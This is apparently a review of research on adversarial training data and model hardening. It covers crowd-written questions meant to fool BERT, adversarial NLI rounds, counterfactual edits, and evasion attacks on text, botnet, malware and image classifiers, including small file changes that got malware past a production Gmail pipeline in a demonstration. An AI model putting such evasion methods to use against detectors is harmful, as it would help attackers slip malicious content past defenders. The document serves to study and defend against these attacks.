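| Test questions | Trained on control group's questions | Trained on random draw from BERT group | Trained on questions that fooled BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written to fool BiDAF | 40.0 | 48.0 | 46.3 |
| Written to fool BERT | 20.0 | 31.3 | 30.2 |
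| Written to fool RoBERTa | 12.8 | 21.3 | 21.9 |
| Real search queries | 51.0 | 50.6 | 41.4 |
| SQuAD | 66.4 | 65.4 | 60.0 |
| NewsQA | 44.0 | 39.5 | 33.8 |
| TriviaQA | 47.0 | 43.3 | 37.0 |
| DROP | 24.4 | 38.1 | 34.1 |

The first three rows are adversarial test sets from an earlier project. Training on questions that fooled BERT raised scores on these sets by 6 to 10 points, but ELECTRA did no better on them after training on questions written against ELECTRA itself.

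The datasets in the last four rows are among 12 that researchers use to test question answering outside the training data. RoBERTa scored lower on 11 of the 12 after training on the questions that had fooled BERT than after training on the control group's questions. In the same comparison, BERT scored significantly lower on 9 of the 12, by more than 10 points on 6 of them.

The real Google queries come from the Natural Questions dataset and are the closest thing in the experiment to a natural test. On these queries, the random draw lowered RoBERTa's score by only 0.4 points and the other two models' scores by 2 or 3, while the questions that had fooled BERT lowered RoBERTa's score by almost 10. Most of the drop therefore came from keeping only the questions that fooled BERT.

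One reason is that the successful questions include fewer of some ordinary kinds. In validation sets of 1,130 questions each, 148 of the control group's questions began with "when", compared with 103 in the random draw and 50 of the successful questions. For "who", the counts were 220, 182 and 159. BERT was probably good at finding dates and people, so workers who wanted the bonus asked about something else. Of 100 questions from the random draw, 18 needed numerical reasoning, compared with 7 of 100 from the control group. This may explain why DROP is the exception in the table, because it is itself an adversarial dataset built around this kind of reasoning.

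Workers' wrong answers may be another reason. If a worker highlights the wrong phrase and the model gives the right one, the question counts as a success. Other workers checked only about a fifth of the questions, so mislabelled ones may well be more common among the successes than in the random draw.

### Why the control needs the same amount of data

Developers rarely train on adversarial examples alone. Kaushik and colleagues therefore also added each set to the 23,100 search queries on which they had first trained their models. Averaging the published scores over the 12 outside datasets gives these results:

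| Training data | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Search queries only | 20.2 | 46.6 |
| With questions that fooled BERT | 29.3 | 42.2 |
| With random draw from BERT group | 33.6 | 47.0 |
| With control group's questions | 35.4 | 47.7 |

Adding the successful adversarial questions raised BERT's score by 9 points, while adding the same number of ordinary questions about the same passages raised it by 15. BERT gained from having more questions of this general form, which could be mistaken for transfer without the comparison to ordinary questions. RoBERTa, which started from a much higher score, lost more than 4 points on average from the successful questions and gained about 1 from the ordinary ones. On held-out search queries, every addition lowered both models' scores by 0.5 to 1.2 points.

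Many of the experiments described so far lack this control. They compare a model trained on original data with one trained on original and crafted data. That comparison can show whether the crafted examples helped, but a developer with a fixed budget needs to know whether ordinary examples would have helped more.

The experiment used one task, models from 2019 and 2020, and a single round with a fixed target model. Workers can keep earning the bonus by fooling such a model with the same trick, but they have to find new tricks if it is trained on each batch of their examples.

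### Three rounds of Adversarial NLI

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, collected data for natural language inference in several rounds. A worker received a passage and a label, such as "contradiction", and wrote sentences that fitted the label until the model got one wrong or the worker ran out of attempts. Other people then checked the sentences that had fooled the model. After each round, the team trained a stronger model on the new data for the next workers to write against. The share of sentences confirmed as model errors was 18.3% in the first round, 8.1% in the second and 8.6% in the third. The third round also used more varied texts, such as news, fiction and court transcripts.

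The three rounds produced about 163,000 training examples. Adding them to RoBERTa's training data raised its accuracy from 24.2% to 48.9% on the second round's test set and from 22.4% to 44.4% on the third's, compared with about 33% for guessing on either.

But much of that improvement does not require understanding the passage. Nie and colleagues also trained and tested a version of RoBERTa on the workers' sentences alone, without the passages. It scored 46.3% and 42.8% on the same two tests, within 3 points of the full model. The workers' wording evidently reveals part of the answer, for instance if people use more negation when they write contradictions. Nie and colleagues take the small difference as a sign of how hard the tests are, and point out that RoBERTa trained only on their data still reached about 86% on MultiNLI, so it must have learned something of general use. Both readings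 can be true, but a higher score on these two test sets is poor evidence of better reasoning. Reading the passage made a large difference on the first round's test set, where the full model scored 73.8% and the restricted one 49.7%.

To control for the amount of data, Nie and colleagues replaced part of the ordinary training data, drawn from MultiNLI and the older SNLI, with an equal number of adversarial examples. Accuracy on the first round's adversarial questions rose from 45.1% to 72.6%. On SNLI it went from 92.5% to 92.3%, and on the two halves of MultiNLI from 89.8% to 90.3% and from 89.7% to 89.6%. They conclude that adversarial data are more efficient, including for SNLI and MultiNLI, but such small changes suggest that the two kinds of data are about equally useful for the ordinary tests. Unlike in question answering, the replacement did not noticeably lower accuracy on those tests.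 One difference is that the training set of *Adversarial NLI* includes sentences the model had classified correctly, so it is closer to Kaushik's random draw than to his set of successes.

The gain was clearer on a rule-generated test of numerical reasoning, where accuracy rose from 62.1% to 80.6%. About a third of the examples in the first two rounds involved numbers or dates, and the model improved mainly on the kinds of problems workers had targeted most. On a similar test with misleading word overlap, accuracy fell from 67.9% to 67.4%.

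### Twenty rounds on ten paragraphs

Kaushik's result did not settle whether many more rounds would eventually cover enough of the language to help on other data. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* by shrinking the task to only ten paragraphs, taken from scientific, historical, biographical and narrative books. Workers wrote sentences that either followed from a paragraph or did not.

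Workers wrote 550 new sentences per round in each of three conditions, for 20 rounds. In the first condition, they saw no model. In the second, they wrote against a RoBERTa model that stayed the same throughout, and in the third, against one that the team retrained after every round on everything collected so far. Each worker took part in only one condition. At least three other people labelled each sentence, and the team discarded sentences on which the labellers disagreed too much, leaving about 7,000 to 7,700 per condition.

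For the test, three members of the team and five other researchers wrote 1,000 sentences about the same ten paragraphs without using a model. The team removed 21 that crowd workers often labelled differently. People agreed with the remaining labels 93.2% of the time.

Ordinary data gave higher accuracy for the first four rounds, but its results then levelled off. After 20 rounds, training on data written against the updated model gave 84.4% accuracy and 26% fewer errors than training on ordinary data, which implies an accuracy of about 79% for ordinary data. Data written against the unchanging model gave a result in between, and all the differences were statistically significant. The examples did more than correct flaws peculiar to RoBERTa, because they also helped a different model, ALBERT, which reached 85.8% with data from the updated condition, 84.6% with data from the unchanging one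 and 83.1% with ordinary data.

Wallace and colleagues attribute the result to variety. With the sets cut to equal size, the sentences written against the updated model contained 25,600 different word pairs, compared with 23,300 in the ordinary set, and averaged 12.1 words instead of 10.1. Their labels were also harder to predict from the sentences alone. A model given no paragraphs predicted 69.7% of them correctly, compared with 75.4% for the ordinary data.

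The early rounds of Wallace's study agree with Kaushik's experiment, and the later rounds suggest why Kaushik's result might have been different with more data. After four rounds, workers in each condition had written about 220 sentences per paragraph, while Kaushik's training sets contain about three questions per passage. Matching Wallace's density on all 3,412 passages in the BERT sets would take about 750,000 questions. This is only a rough guide to the scale because the tasks differ. Each adversarial example in Wallace's study also cost about twice as much as an ordinary one.

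The models from all three conditions became better at judging statements about the ten paragraphs, but not measurably better at inference in general. On MultiNLI and on HANS, the challenge set for word order, they scored about the same as the starting model.

The expert test is more independent than one made by the same workers, but it does not represent ordinary use. The experts tried to write difficult sentences, and the team based its list of challenges loosely on an analysis of *Adversarial NLI*. The test may therefore favour the kinds of reasoning that people use to fool models. The adversarial data might help less with everyday questions, such as ones about Michael Faraday's childhood, the subject of one of the paragraphs.

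### Counterfactual edits

People can also make counterfactual edits to existing examples, changing only the words needed to give each example a different label. A model trained on both the original and the edited version should learn to use those words and ignore the rest. Researchers hoped this would stop models from relying on accidental patterns.

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, compared such edits with the same amount of ordinary data. They trained RoBERTa on three sets: 1,700 SNLI sentence pairs together with workers' edits of them (8,300 examples in all), 8,300 ordinary SNLI examples, and the 1,700 original pairs alone. On MultiNLI, training on the edited set gave better results than training on the originals alone, but no better than training on the ordinary set.

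Editing an existing example adds less new language than writing one from scratch. The edited set contained 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set and 21,500 in the originals alone. People also seem to need about as long to edit an example as to write one.

On the challenge set that adds "and false is not true" to ordinary sentences, the model trained on the edited set did worse than the model trained on the originals alone, even though its training data also included those originals. Huang and colleagues suspected that the edits had strengthened a link between negation words and contradiction.

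### How a narrow edit hides a useful feature

Joshi and He (2021) give an explanation for these results in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. Suppose an editor makes the negative review "a dull plot that drags" positive by replacing "dull" with "gripping" and leaving the rest unchanged. The phrase "that drags" now appears in one negative review and one positive one. A model trained on such pairs will treat the phrase as irrelevant, although in real reviews it is a good sign of a complaint.

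In their toy model, the label $y$ is $1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and each example has three groups of features. Editors change the useful features $x_1$ but not the useful features $x_2$ or the misleading clue $x_s$, which predicts the label in the training data but may not elsewhere. Given the label, the groups follow normal distributions with unit variance and means $y\mu_1$, $y\mu_2$ and $y\mu_s$. Because $\|\mu_1\|^2+\|\mu_2\|^2=1$ and $\|\mu_s\|^2=1$, the clue is as informative in training as all the useful features together. The edits affect a share $a=\|\mu_1\|^2$ of the useful signal. A linear model learns its weights by least squares from unlimited data.

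1. **Without edits**, the weights are $\tfrac13(\mu_1,\mu_2,\mu_s)$. Nothing in the data distinguishes the clue from the useful features, so the model relies on both.
2. **With complete edits**, the editor moves $x_1$ and $x_2$ to where they would lie for the opposite label and flips the label. The clue stays where it was, so across each pair it appears with both labels and tells the model nothing. The weights become $\tfrac12(\mu_1,\mu_2,0)$, and the model ignores the clue, as intended.
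3. **With narrow edits**, the editor moves only $x_1$. Now $x_2$ also stays in place while the label flips, so the model discards it along with the clue. The weights are $\tfrac{1}{1+a}(\mu_1,0,0)$.

Joshi and He then test the models on data where the clue has no relation to the label. They measure error as the average squared difference from the output of the model with complete edits. This error is $1/6$ without edits. With narrow edits, it is larger than that when

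$$\frac{1-a}{2(1+a)} > \frac16, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad a < \tfrac12$$

Joshi and He put the threshold at about 0.77, but their derivation omits the correlation between $x_1$ and $x_2$, which exists because both depend on the label. When that correlation is included, narrow edits are worse than no edits if they change less than half of the useful signal.

Classification accuracy has the same threshold. It is $\Phi(1/\sqrt2)$, or 76%, without edits and $\Phi(1)$, or 84%, with complete edits. With narrow edits that touch a fraction $a$ of the signal, it is $\Phi(\sqrt a)$, which is only 69% when $a$ is a quarter.

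These figures assume that the clue becomes useless in the test. If it still worked as it did in training, the model trained without edits would reach 92%, and even complete edits would lower accuracy. If the clue pointed the wrong way, the model trained without edits would fall to 50%, and even narrow edits would help. The value of the edits therefore depends on how the clue behaves in deployment, which the toy model does not predict.

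### Narrow edits in real data

Joshi and He looked for the same effect in real edits of SNLI sentences. They sorted the edits by type and trained RoBERTa on 700 originals with 700 edits of a single type, or on 1,400 ordinary examples. These are some of the accuracies on test sets that each contain one type of edit:

| Training data | Replaced words | Inserted words | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 75.2% | 74.9% | 69.3% |
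| Replaced words | 79.7% | 68.6% | 66.0% |
| Inserted words | 67.8% | 79.3% | 55.0% |

Training on each kind of edit raised accuracy on new edits of that kind and lowered it on the other kinds shown here. Replacing whole phrases, a broader kind of edit, lowered accuracy less, probably because it overlaps with several other kinds. As in Wallace's study, variety helped even with the amount of data fixed. Accuracy on MultiNLI rose when the 1,400 examples included more kinds of edit.

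The harm also depends on the share of edits in the training set. When edits made up only 10% of a larger set of 7,000 examples, models did about as well on unfamiliar types as a model trained on ordinary data, but they also gained less on the familiar type.

Training on edits of all types together beat training on ordinary data only when the training set had fewer than about 2,000 examples. With larger sets, ordinary examples gave higher accuracy on MultiNLI, perhaps because they kept adding useful new features while workers repeated the same sorts of edit. Edits also helped less when the starting model was stronger. In one comparison using equal amounts of data, BERT scored 60.2% with edits and 59.7% without, but RoBERTa scored 70.0% with edits and 73.8% without.

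Joshi and He also confirmed Huang's suspicion about negation. Among sentences with "no" or "not", a larger share were labelled as contradictions in the edited set than in the ordinary one, as expected if workers often reversed a sentence's meaning by adding "not". The team then tested models on MultiNLI sentences that contain a negation word but are not contradictions. Models trained on ordinary data got 63.3% right, and those trained on the edited set got 55.7%. People wrote these sentences for a dataset, but not to expose this error, so they give a better idea of the likely harm than the artificial phrase does.

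### Language models as writers

A language model can write counterfactual examples far more cheaply than people can, which changes how they compare with ordinary data on cost. *Retrieval-guided Counterfactual Generation for QA* (Paranjape, Lamm and Tenney, 2021) started with 90,000 search queries from Natural Questions. For each query, a question-answering system found passages with plausible but wrong answers, and a language model wrote new questions to which those answers were right. Six other models tried to answer each new question, and the team kept the question if at least five gave the expected answer. For each query, the team then chose the remaining question closest to it in wording. About a quarter of the questions in a hand-checked sample still had errors after this filter.

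The effect on real search queries depended on the task. When the system received the right passage along with the question, adding 90,000 generated questions lowered its score from 70.9% to 70.2%. When it had to find the passage itself, the score rose from 37.7% to 39.1%. Adding the same number of generated questions about randomly chosen passages gave 37.5%, so the improvement did not come just from more synthetic text. Paranjape and colleagues suggest that similar but different questions help the system learn which passages to retrieve.

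They also compared adding generated questions with adding the same number of real ones, using BioASQ, a set of questions written by biomedical experts. A model trained on 1,000 expert questions had an exact-match score of 23.7%. Adding another 1,000 expert questions raised the score to 25.8%, while adding 1,000 generated questions instead raised it to 26.8%. On F1, which gives credit for partly correct answers, the expert questions alone did better, scoring 45.9 against 44.6 for the mixture. When real questions were scarce, generated ones therefore helped about as much, and they can be useful because nobody has to write each one.

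The language model in this study did not select questions based on whether they fooled the system being trained. Kazoom and colleagues did select examples this way, and their large gain on MultiNLI remained when they used paraphrases as a control. But the ordinary questions in Kaushik's experiment were a stronger control because they added new content, while paraphrases repeat what the model has already seen.

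## Experiments on hardening against realistic attacks

Attackers keep altering their malware until a version gets past the detector, so the relevant test of a detector's training is a realistic attack. But realistic examples are slow to produce, and for many tasks nobody has published a program that generates them. Dyrmishi and colleagues tested whether training on quickly made, unrealistic examples also protects a model against realistic attacks. They call any training on adversarial examples "hardening", and they tried it on text, botnet traffic and Windows malware.

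### Feature space and problem space

Many classifiers receive only a summary of the object they classify. A botnet detector takes as input a list of numbers computed from network traffic, and a malware detector may take a list of a file's properties. Each entry in the list is a feature. The feature space is the set of all possible lists, while the actual traffic or files belong to the problem space.

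A feature-space attack edits the numbers directly. This is fast, because the attack can follow the model's gradient, but the edited list may describe something that could not exist. Suppose a record shows 10 connections, 100 bytes per connection and 1,000 bytes in total. If an attack raises only the total to 1,200, the detector will still classify the record, although no traffic could produce it. A constrained attack would also have to change one of the other figures, for instance by raising the bytes per connection to 120. If $X$ is the feature space and $\Omega$ the set of constraints, such an attack searches only

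$$X_\Omega = \{x \in X : x \text{ satisfies every constraint in } \Omega\}$$

Other constraints limit a feature to a certain range or rule out changes to it altogether.

A problem-space attack alters the object itself and then recomputes its features. A list of features usually can't be turned back into a working file, so the attack has to try changes and check each result. The altered object must still do what it did before, look plausible to a human analyst and survive any clean-up before classification. Satisfying the constraints in $\Omega$ does not guarantee all this, because the researchers who wrote them may have missed some.

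### Results in three domains

For text, Dyrmishi and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, for one round on ordinary text and four on adversarial examples. These examples came from either DeepWordBug, which edits characters, or TextFooler, which substitutes synonyms. They counted the character edits as unrealistic, partly because the proofreading tool LanguageTool filtered out 87.4% of the successful ones, compared with 7.31% of TextFooler's.

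They then attacked each model with TextFooler and with PWWS, another program that replaces words with synonyms. PWWS gives the fairer comparison, since none of the models had trained on its examples. Accuracy under attack by PWWS was:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Character edits | Synonym edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | 12.22% | 19.57% | 27.51% |
| Offensive tweets | 18.45% | 28.01% | 44.95% |
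| News topics | 32.37% | 39.87% | 45.72% |

The character edits gave between 36% and 56% of the improvement that the synonym edits did. Extending training from 5 rounds to 20, which used about four times as many character edits, did not close the gap. Synonym edits lowered clean accuracy by 3.2 points on film reviews, and character edits lowered it by 3.9 points on tweets, though Dyrmishi and colleagues describe the effect on clean accuracy as negligible.

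On botnet traffic, training on unrealistic examples protected detectors as well as training on realistic ones. The realistic attack was FENCE, which changes the most influential feature and then adjusts all the features that depend on it. The unrealistic one was projected gradient descent (PGD), the method of Mądry and colleagues, which takes little computation but produced no examples that satisfied the known constraints. Detectors with ordinary training recognised 0%, 85% and 71% of the altered records from the Neris, Rbot and Virut botnets, respectively. After training on examples from either attack, they recognised 100% for all three.

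Training with PGD also reduced ordinary performance less than training with FENCE did. Dyrmishi and colleagues measured performance with AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random botnet record as more suspicious than a random normal one. For Virut, AUC fell from 79.96% to 78.75% after training with PGD and to 71.91% after training with FENCE.

However, a score of 100% under attack does not account for false alarms. The attacks only disguised botnet traffic as normal, so a detector that flagged everything would also score 100%. AUC does not rule this out, because it measures how the detector ranks records, not where it sets the alarm threshold. Less than 1% of the training records came from botnets, so even a small rise in the false alarm rate could add more false alarms than there are real detections. The Rbot detector started out weak, with an AUC of 63.52%, compared with 50% for guessing.

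The malware experiment had the opposite result. The team trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, on files described by 24,222 features. The realistic attack, AIMED, repeatedly alters a malicious file and runs the variants in an isolated environment to check that they still work. The examples that took less computation to generate came from PGD and from MoEvA2, a search that can run with or without constraints. For each method, the team retrained the forest with added examples made from 1,500 malicious files.

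| Added training examples | Ordinary files | Files altered by AIMED |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.60% | 76.25% |
| PGD | 90.60% | 76.83% |
| MoEvA2 without constraints | 90.71% | 75.35% |
| MoEvA2 with constraints | 90.60% | 75.75% |
| AIMED | 91.20% | 95.24% |

The test included about 1,070 malicious files, so PGD's gain of 0.58 points is roughly six files. Raising the number of examples that take little compute to generate to 6,000 made no difference. The examples from the constrained version of MoEvA2 all satisfied the constraints the team had specified but gave no protection.

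PGD was also at a disadvantage because a random forest has no gradient to follow. The team instead made the PGD examples against a neural network of similar quality and used them to retrain the forest. Those examples may have exposed the network's weak points more than the forest's. This cannot fully explain PGD's poor result, because MoEvA2 does not need gradients and did no better.

### Direction and aggressiveness

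To explain why the cheap examples worked in one domain and failed in another, Dyrmishi and colleagues compared the changes that the attacks made to the same originals. Let $\delta_u$ be the change made by the unrealistic attack and $\delta_r$ the change made by the realistic one. Cosine similarity measures how closely their directions agree:

$$\cos(\delta_u, \delta_r) = \frac{\delta_u \cdot \delta_r}{\|\delta_u\|\,\|\delta_r\|}$$

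It is 1 if both attacks push an input in the same direction and 0 if the directions are at right angles. The second measure, aggressiveness, is the size of the change relative to a natural yardstick:

$$\text{aggressiveness} = \frac{D(x, \hat{x})}{D(x, x^{nn})}$$

Here $D$ is distance, $x$ is the original input and $\hat{x}$ is the altered one. $x^{nn}$ is the nearest original example of the attacker's target class that the model classifies correctly. For malware, it is the nearest harmless file that the model classifies as harmless. A value of 0.5 means that the attack moved the input by half the distance between $x$ and $x^{nn}$.

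| Task | Cosine similarity | Aggressiveness, cheap attack | Aggressiveness, realistic attack | Protection from cheap examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.84 | Partial |
| Offensive tweets | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 | Partial |
| Neris | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.49 | Complete |
| Rbot | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.09 | Complete |
| Virut | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.54 | Complete |
| Malware (PGD) | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 | Almost none |

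Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples that take little compute to generate help if their perturbations are similar to those of realistic examples in direction and aggressiveness. The malware result is consistent with this, since PGD perturbed the inputs in a different direction and only slightly.

The two measures do not explain why protection was only partial for text but better for botnets, though. Cosine similarity is nearly the same in both cases, and the attacks' aggressiveness matches more closely for text than for the botnets Neris and Virut, where FENCE moved records about four times as far as PGD. Dyrmishi and colleagues point to other properties to explain the difference. In the botnet data, both attacks made their largest change to the same feature, the volume of data sent through one port. In the text data, TextFooler's examples were more spread out than DeepWordBug's,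 so DeepWordBug's character edits may have left some regions uncovered.

These explanations are plausible, but the team chose them after seeing the results. With only three domains, several measures could fit the results by chance. The domains also differ in model type and training procedure, which was fine-tuning for text, adversarial training for botnets and a single retraining for malware. A stronger test would measure the cosine similarity on a new task, predict how much protection the easily generated examples will give, and only then train the model.

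The measurements also have problems. For text, the team compared the directions of attacks in the model's last hidden layer. Any edit that flips the label has to move the sentence towards the other class in that layer, so two successful attacks will tend to point the same way however they changed the words. For malware, the published standard deviation of aggressiveness is 629.34 for constrained MoEvA2 and 0 for AIMED. The first figure is impossible because the MoEvA2 values are positive and average 0.02 over a few thousand files. If the two entries were swapped in the table, a few extreme files may account for much of AIMED's average of 42.26.

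### Does realism explain the results?

Dyrmishi and colleagues count TextFooler as realistic because it is supposed to satisfy the four constraints that Morris and colleagues described. But Morris and colleagues found that TextFooler often breaks them, as did a later survey by members of Dyrmishi's team. By those findings, the text experiment compares two unrealistic attacks. Training on text where one program has replaced words with synonyms helps more against another synonym program than training on misspellings does. The similarity between the two synonym programs would explain this result, whether or not either attack is realistic. Some of the added robustness may also come from models keeping the old label after the text's meaning has changed.

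Which attacks are realistic also depends on the attacker. Someone who posts an insult can misspell it and still expect readers to understand it, so for offensive tweets, character edits may be closer to real attacks than synonym substitutions are, unless the filter corrects spelling first.

The best malware result has a similar weakness. The forest that scored 95.24% against AIMED had trained on AIMED's examples, so the result does not show that the forest would resist a different realistic attack.

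Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, tested this on Android apps. They trained more than 1,000 models and used two realistic attacks: PK-Greedy, which uses full knowledge of the detector, and EvadeDroid, which uses none. The table shows how many percentage points of robust accuracy neural networks gained from adversarial training. Each row compares training on a realistic attack with training on JSMA, a feature-space attack that takes little compute, under the same limit on the number of changed features.

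| Features | Realistic attack used in training | Realistic training: gain against PK-Greedy | Realistic training: gain against EvadeDroid | JSMA training: gain against PK-Greedy | JSMA training: gain against EvadeDroid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | PK-Greedy | 63.6 | 0.3 | 59.3 | 48.4 |
| 10,000 | EvadeDroid | 0.0 | 17.7 | 36.3 | 50.9 |
| 379 | PK-Greedy | 63.2 | 31.0 | 47.8 | 61.0 |
| 379 | EvadeDroid | 86.0 | 84.8 | 51.2 | 65.4 |

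With 10,000 features, training on one realistic attack gave no useful protection against the other, while training on JSMA gave a good deal of protection against both. With 379 features, training on EvadeDroid protected well against both. Whether protection carries over to other attacks therefore depends on more than the realism of the training attack.

To look for an explanation of broad protection, Bostani and colleagues compared the features changed during training with those changed during the attack. In the cases of broad protection they examined, many of the same features were important in both. Dyrmishi and colleagues had seen the same pattern in the botnet data, so two studies now support this part of the explanation, although both looked for the pattern only after they had their results.

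Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that if unrealistic examples do not help on a small scale, no number of them will, but Bostani and colleagues found that raising the share of such examples often made neural networks more robust. They give no single reason why these examples worked on Android malware but not on Windows malware. The features, attacks and training procedures all differed. The use of decision trees is unlikely to be the whole reason, because training on JSMA examples gained a single tree in the Android study 46.8 points against PK-Greedy.

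Realistic examples had a clearer advantage in clean performance. With 10,000 features, a linear classifier's F1 score fell from 86.1 to 72.6 after training with PGD, but only to 85.1 after training with PK-Greedy. The neural networks' scores did not fall with either method. Bostani and colleagues report a similar trade-off in *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, by Lucas, Pai and colleagues, where training on unrealistic examples gave detectors that read a program's raw bytes reasonable protection but significantly reduced their clean performance.

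### The cost of realistic examples

The appeal of unrealistic examples is that they are faster to make. In Dyrmishi's experiments, a realistic example took between 3.8 and 22,650 times as long to make as an unrealistic one. The difference hardly matters for text, where a realistic example took 0.57 or 0.7 seconds and an unrealistic one took 0.15. For malware, the times were 45.3 seconds and 0.002 seconds. At those speeds, making 1,500 malware examples takes 3 seconds with PGD and about 19 hours with AIMED.

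A developer may be able to spend 19 hours once, but adversarial training needs new examples in every round. Bostani and colleagues report that their realistic attacks originally took more than 200 seconds per example. They cut this to about one second by working out in advance how each permitted change to an app would affect its features. Even so, one round of training a neural network with PK-Greedy could take about 15 hours.

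A feature-space attack with added constraints can still be slow. MoEvA2 took 36 seconds per example, nearly as long as AIMED, and gave no protection. Designing the attack and writing down the constraints also requires expert knowledge of the domain. Some systems also require changes to the usual training procedure. In *How to train your antivirus*, Cortellazzi, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2024) tried to harden a commercial antivirus model that classifies reports of how programs behave, and found that they could not apply adversarial training to it without modification.

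Attacking a model takes much less work than hardening it. In the three domains Dyrmishi studied, an attacker needed at most about four attempts on average to produce one successful example, while the developer needs thousands of examples for training.

### What real attackers do

Realistic attacks may still be impractical. FENCE produces feasible traffic records, but it needs the detector's gradients, which an outsider rarely has. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that such attacks are impractical against network intrusion detectors because outsiders rarely have this access and cannot easily query the systems. It considers simple changes made without any knowledge of the model the more practical threat. If so, few people would attempt an attack like FENCE, and even perfect protection against it may have little practical value.

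Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for evidence of what attackers do in practice. They found no case in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradients. They then obtained data from a security company that uses a deep-learning detector to find phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 samples, which were passed to human experts. The vast majority differed from everything in the training set. In a small subset of the rest, they found tricks that had been known for decades.

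If these pages are typical, the detector's main difficulty is distribution shift. Training on slightly altered copies of old phishing pages will not cover new pages that resemble none of them.

However, this evidence can miss gradient-based attacks, because the sample consists of pages the detector was uncertain about. An attack that followed the gradient far enough would make the detector misclassify the page with high confidence, and the page would never reach the experts. A database of reported incidents is also likely to miss attacks that nobody noticed. Asked whether real attackers compute gradients, Apruzzese and colleagues answer that they "cannot prove it (yet)".

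They explain the apparent lack of gradient attacks in economic terms. An attacker will choose the cheapest method that works, and expertise in the field may be cheaper than mathematics. In a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with hidden workings, using as few queries as possible. The winners used 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The third-placed team submitted its solution first and the winners submitted last, so query counts alone don't show how much time people spent.

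Real systems also contain more than one model. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection as a series of layers that combine machine learning with other methods. The first layers are meant to stop large-scale attacks, including those that send many queries, and few cases reach the deep-learning model at the end. Because an attacker has to get past every layer, the robust accuracy of a single model may be a poor predictor of how often attacks on the whole system succeed.

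*Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) cites evidence that real phishers are adapting their pages to evade learned detectors. They draw on their knowledge of phishing, so their methods may differ from those of image research. Examples of such pages would be closer to the threat a developer faces than the output of a gradient attack.

Whether the economic argument holds also depends on the system. Gmail uses a model called Magika to identify the type of each attached file and send it to the right malware scanner. Google had published the model with the same parameters that Gmail used, so outsiders could compute its gradients. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) showed that small changes to a file could mislead Magika and, in a demonstration that Gmail had approved, get malware past the whole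 pipeline. They argue that a gradient attack was easier here than the usual ways of hiding malware. Google has since deployed a defence that makes the attack considerably harder. Nasr and colleagues, too, know of very few cases in which real attackers used gradients to do harm.

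## Comparisons across image models

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers trained their own models. Research groups have also published hundreds of photo classifiers, most of them trained on ImageNet. Anyone can run them all on the same new photographs and check whether those trained on crafted images do better.

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. The models included 78 ordinary ones, 86 that developers had tried to make robust (by adversarial training, special augmentation or a changed architecture) and 30 trained on far more data than ImageNet contains. The team called a shift synthetic if it came from altering existing images, and natural if the test images were unmodified. The synthetic shifts included 38 kinds of corruption, such as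 noise, blur and simulated snow, and projected gradient descent attacks.

### Effective robustness

A more accurate model usually does better on new photographs too, so a higher score on a shifted test set may only reflect higher accuracy in general. Taori and colleagues separated the two by first working out what to expect from an ordinary model. They plotted each ordinary model's accuracy on the standard test set against its accuracy on the shifted one. On a log-odds scale the points lay close to a straight line, and this line gives a baseline $\beta(x)$, the shifted accuracy to expect from an ordinary model with standard accuracy $x$. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is its distance above the baseline:

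$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

where $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the standard test set and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ accuracy on the shifted one.

EfficientNet-L2 (NoisyStudent), a very large network trained with 300 million additional images from Google, was one of the best models in the collection. Another team collected the ImageNetV2 test set by repeating the original ImageNet procedure. From the model's ImageNet accuracy, the baseline predicted that it would score 8.6 points lower on ImageNetV2. It actually scored 7.5 points lower, so $\rho = 8.6 - 7.5 = 1.1$ points.

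A model can have positive effective robustness, $\rho$, and still be a bad choice. Suppose, using invented figures, that an ordinary model scores 76% on ImageNet and 64% on new photographs, and that after adversarial training it scores 66% and 57%. If ordinary models with 66% on ImageNet usually reach 53% on the new photographs, $\rho$ is +4 points, yet the model now makes more errors on both sets. Taori and colleagues therefore also calculated relative robustness, $\tau$, which is the change in accuracy on the shifted data that the intervention causes. Here $\tau$ is −7 points. It corresponds to transfer. A method that raises accuracy equally on both sets can have no effective robustness and still prevent many errors.

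*What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) uses "effective robustness" in a second sense, as accuracy on shifted data divided by standard accuracy, with no baseline. Values from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

### Little transfer from synthetic to natural shifts

On ImageNetV2, standard accuracy predicted shifted accuracy almost perfectly among ordinary models ($r^2 = 1.00$ after rounding). The fit was nearly as good ($r^2 = 0.95$) on ObjectNet, which contains photos of household objects in unusual positions and from unusual angles. Most models intended to be robust lay close to the same lines.

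Success on synthetic shifts also did not predict which models were the exceptions. Excluding ordinary models, the correlation between effective robustness to image corruptions and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was 0.24. The same correlation for gradient attacks was −0.05. The link Ford and colleagues found between errors on noisy images and nearby adversarial examples may well hold for these models, but both of those measures are synthetic.

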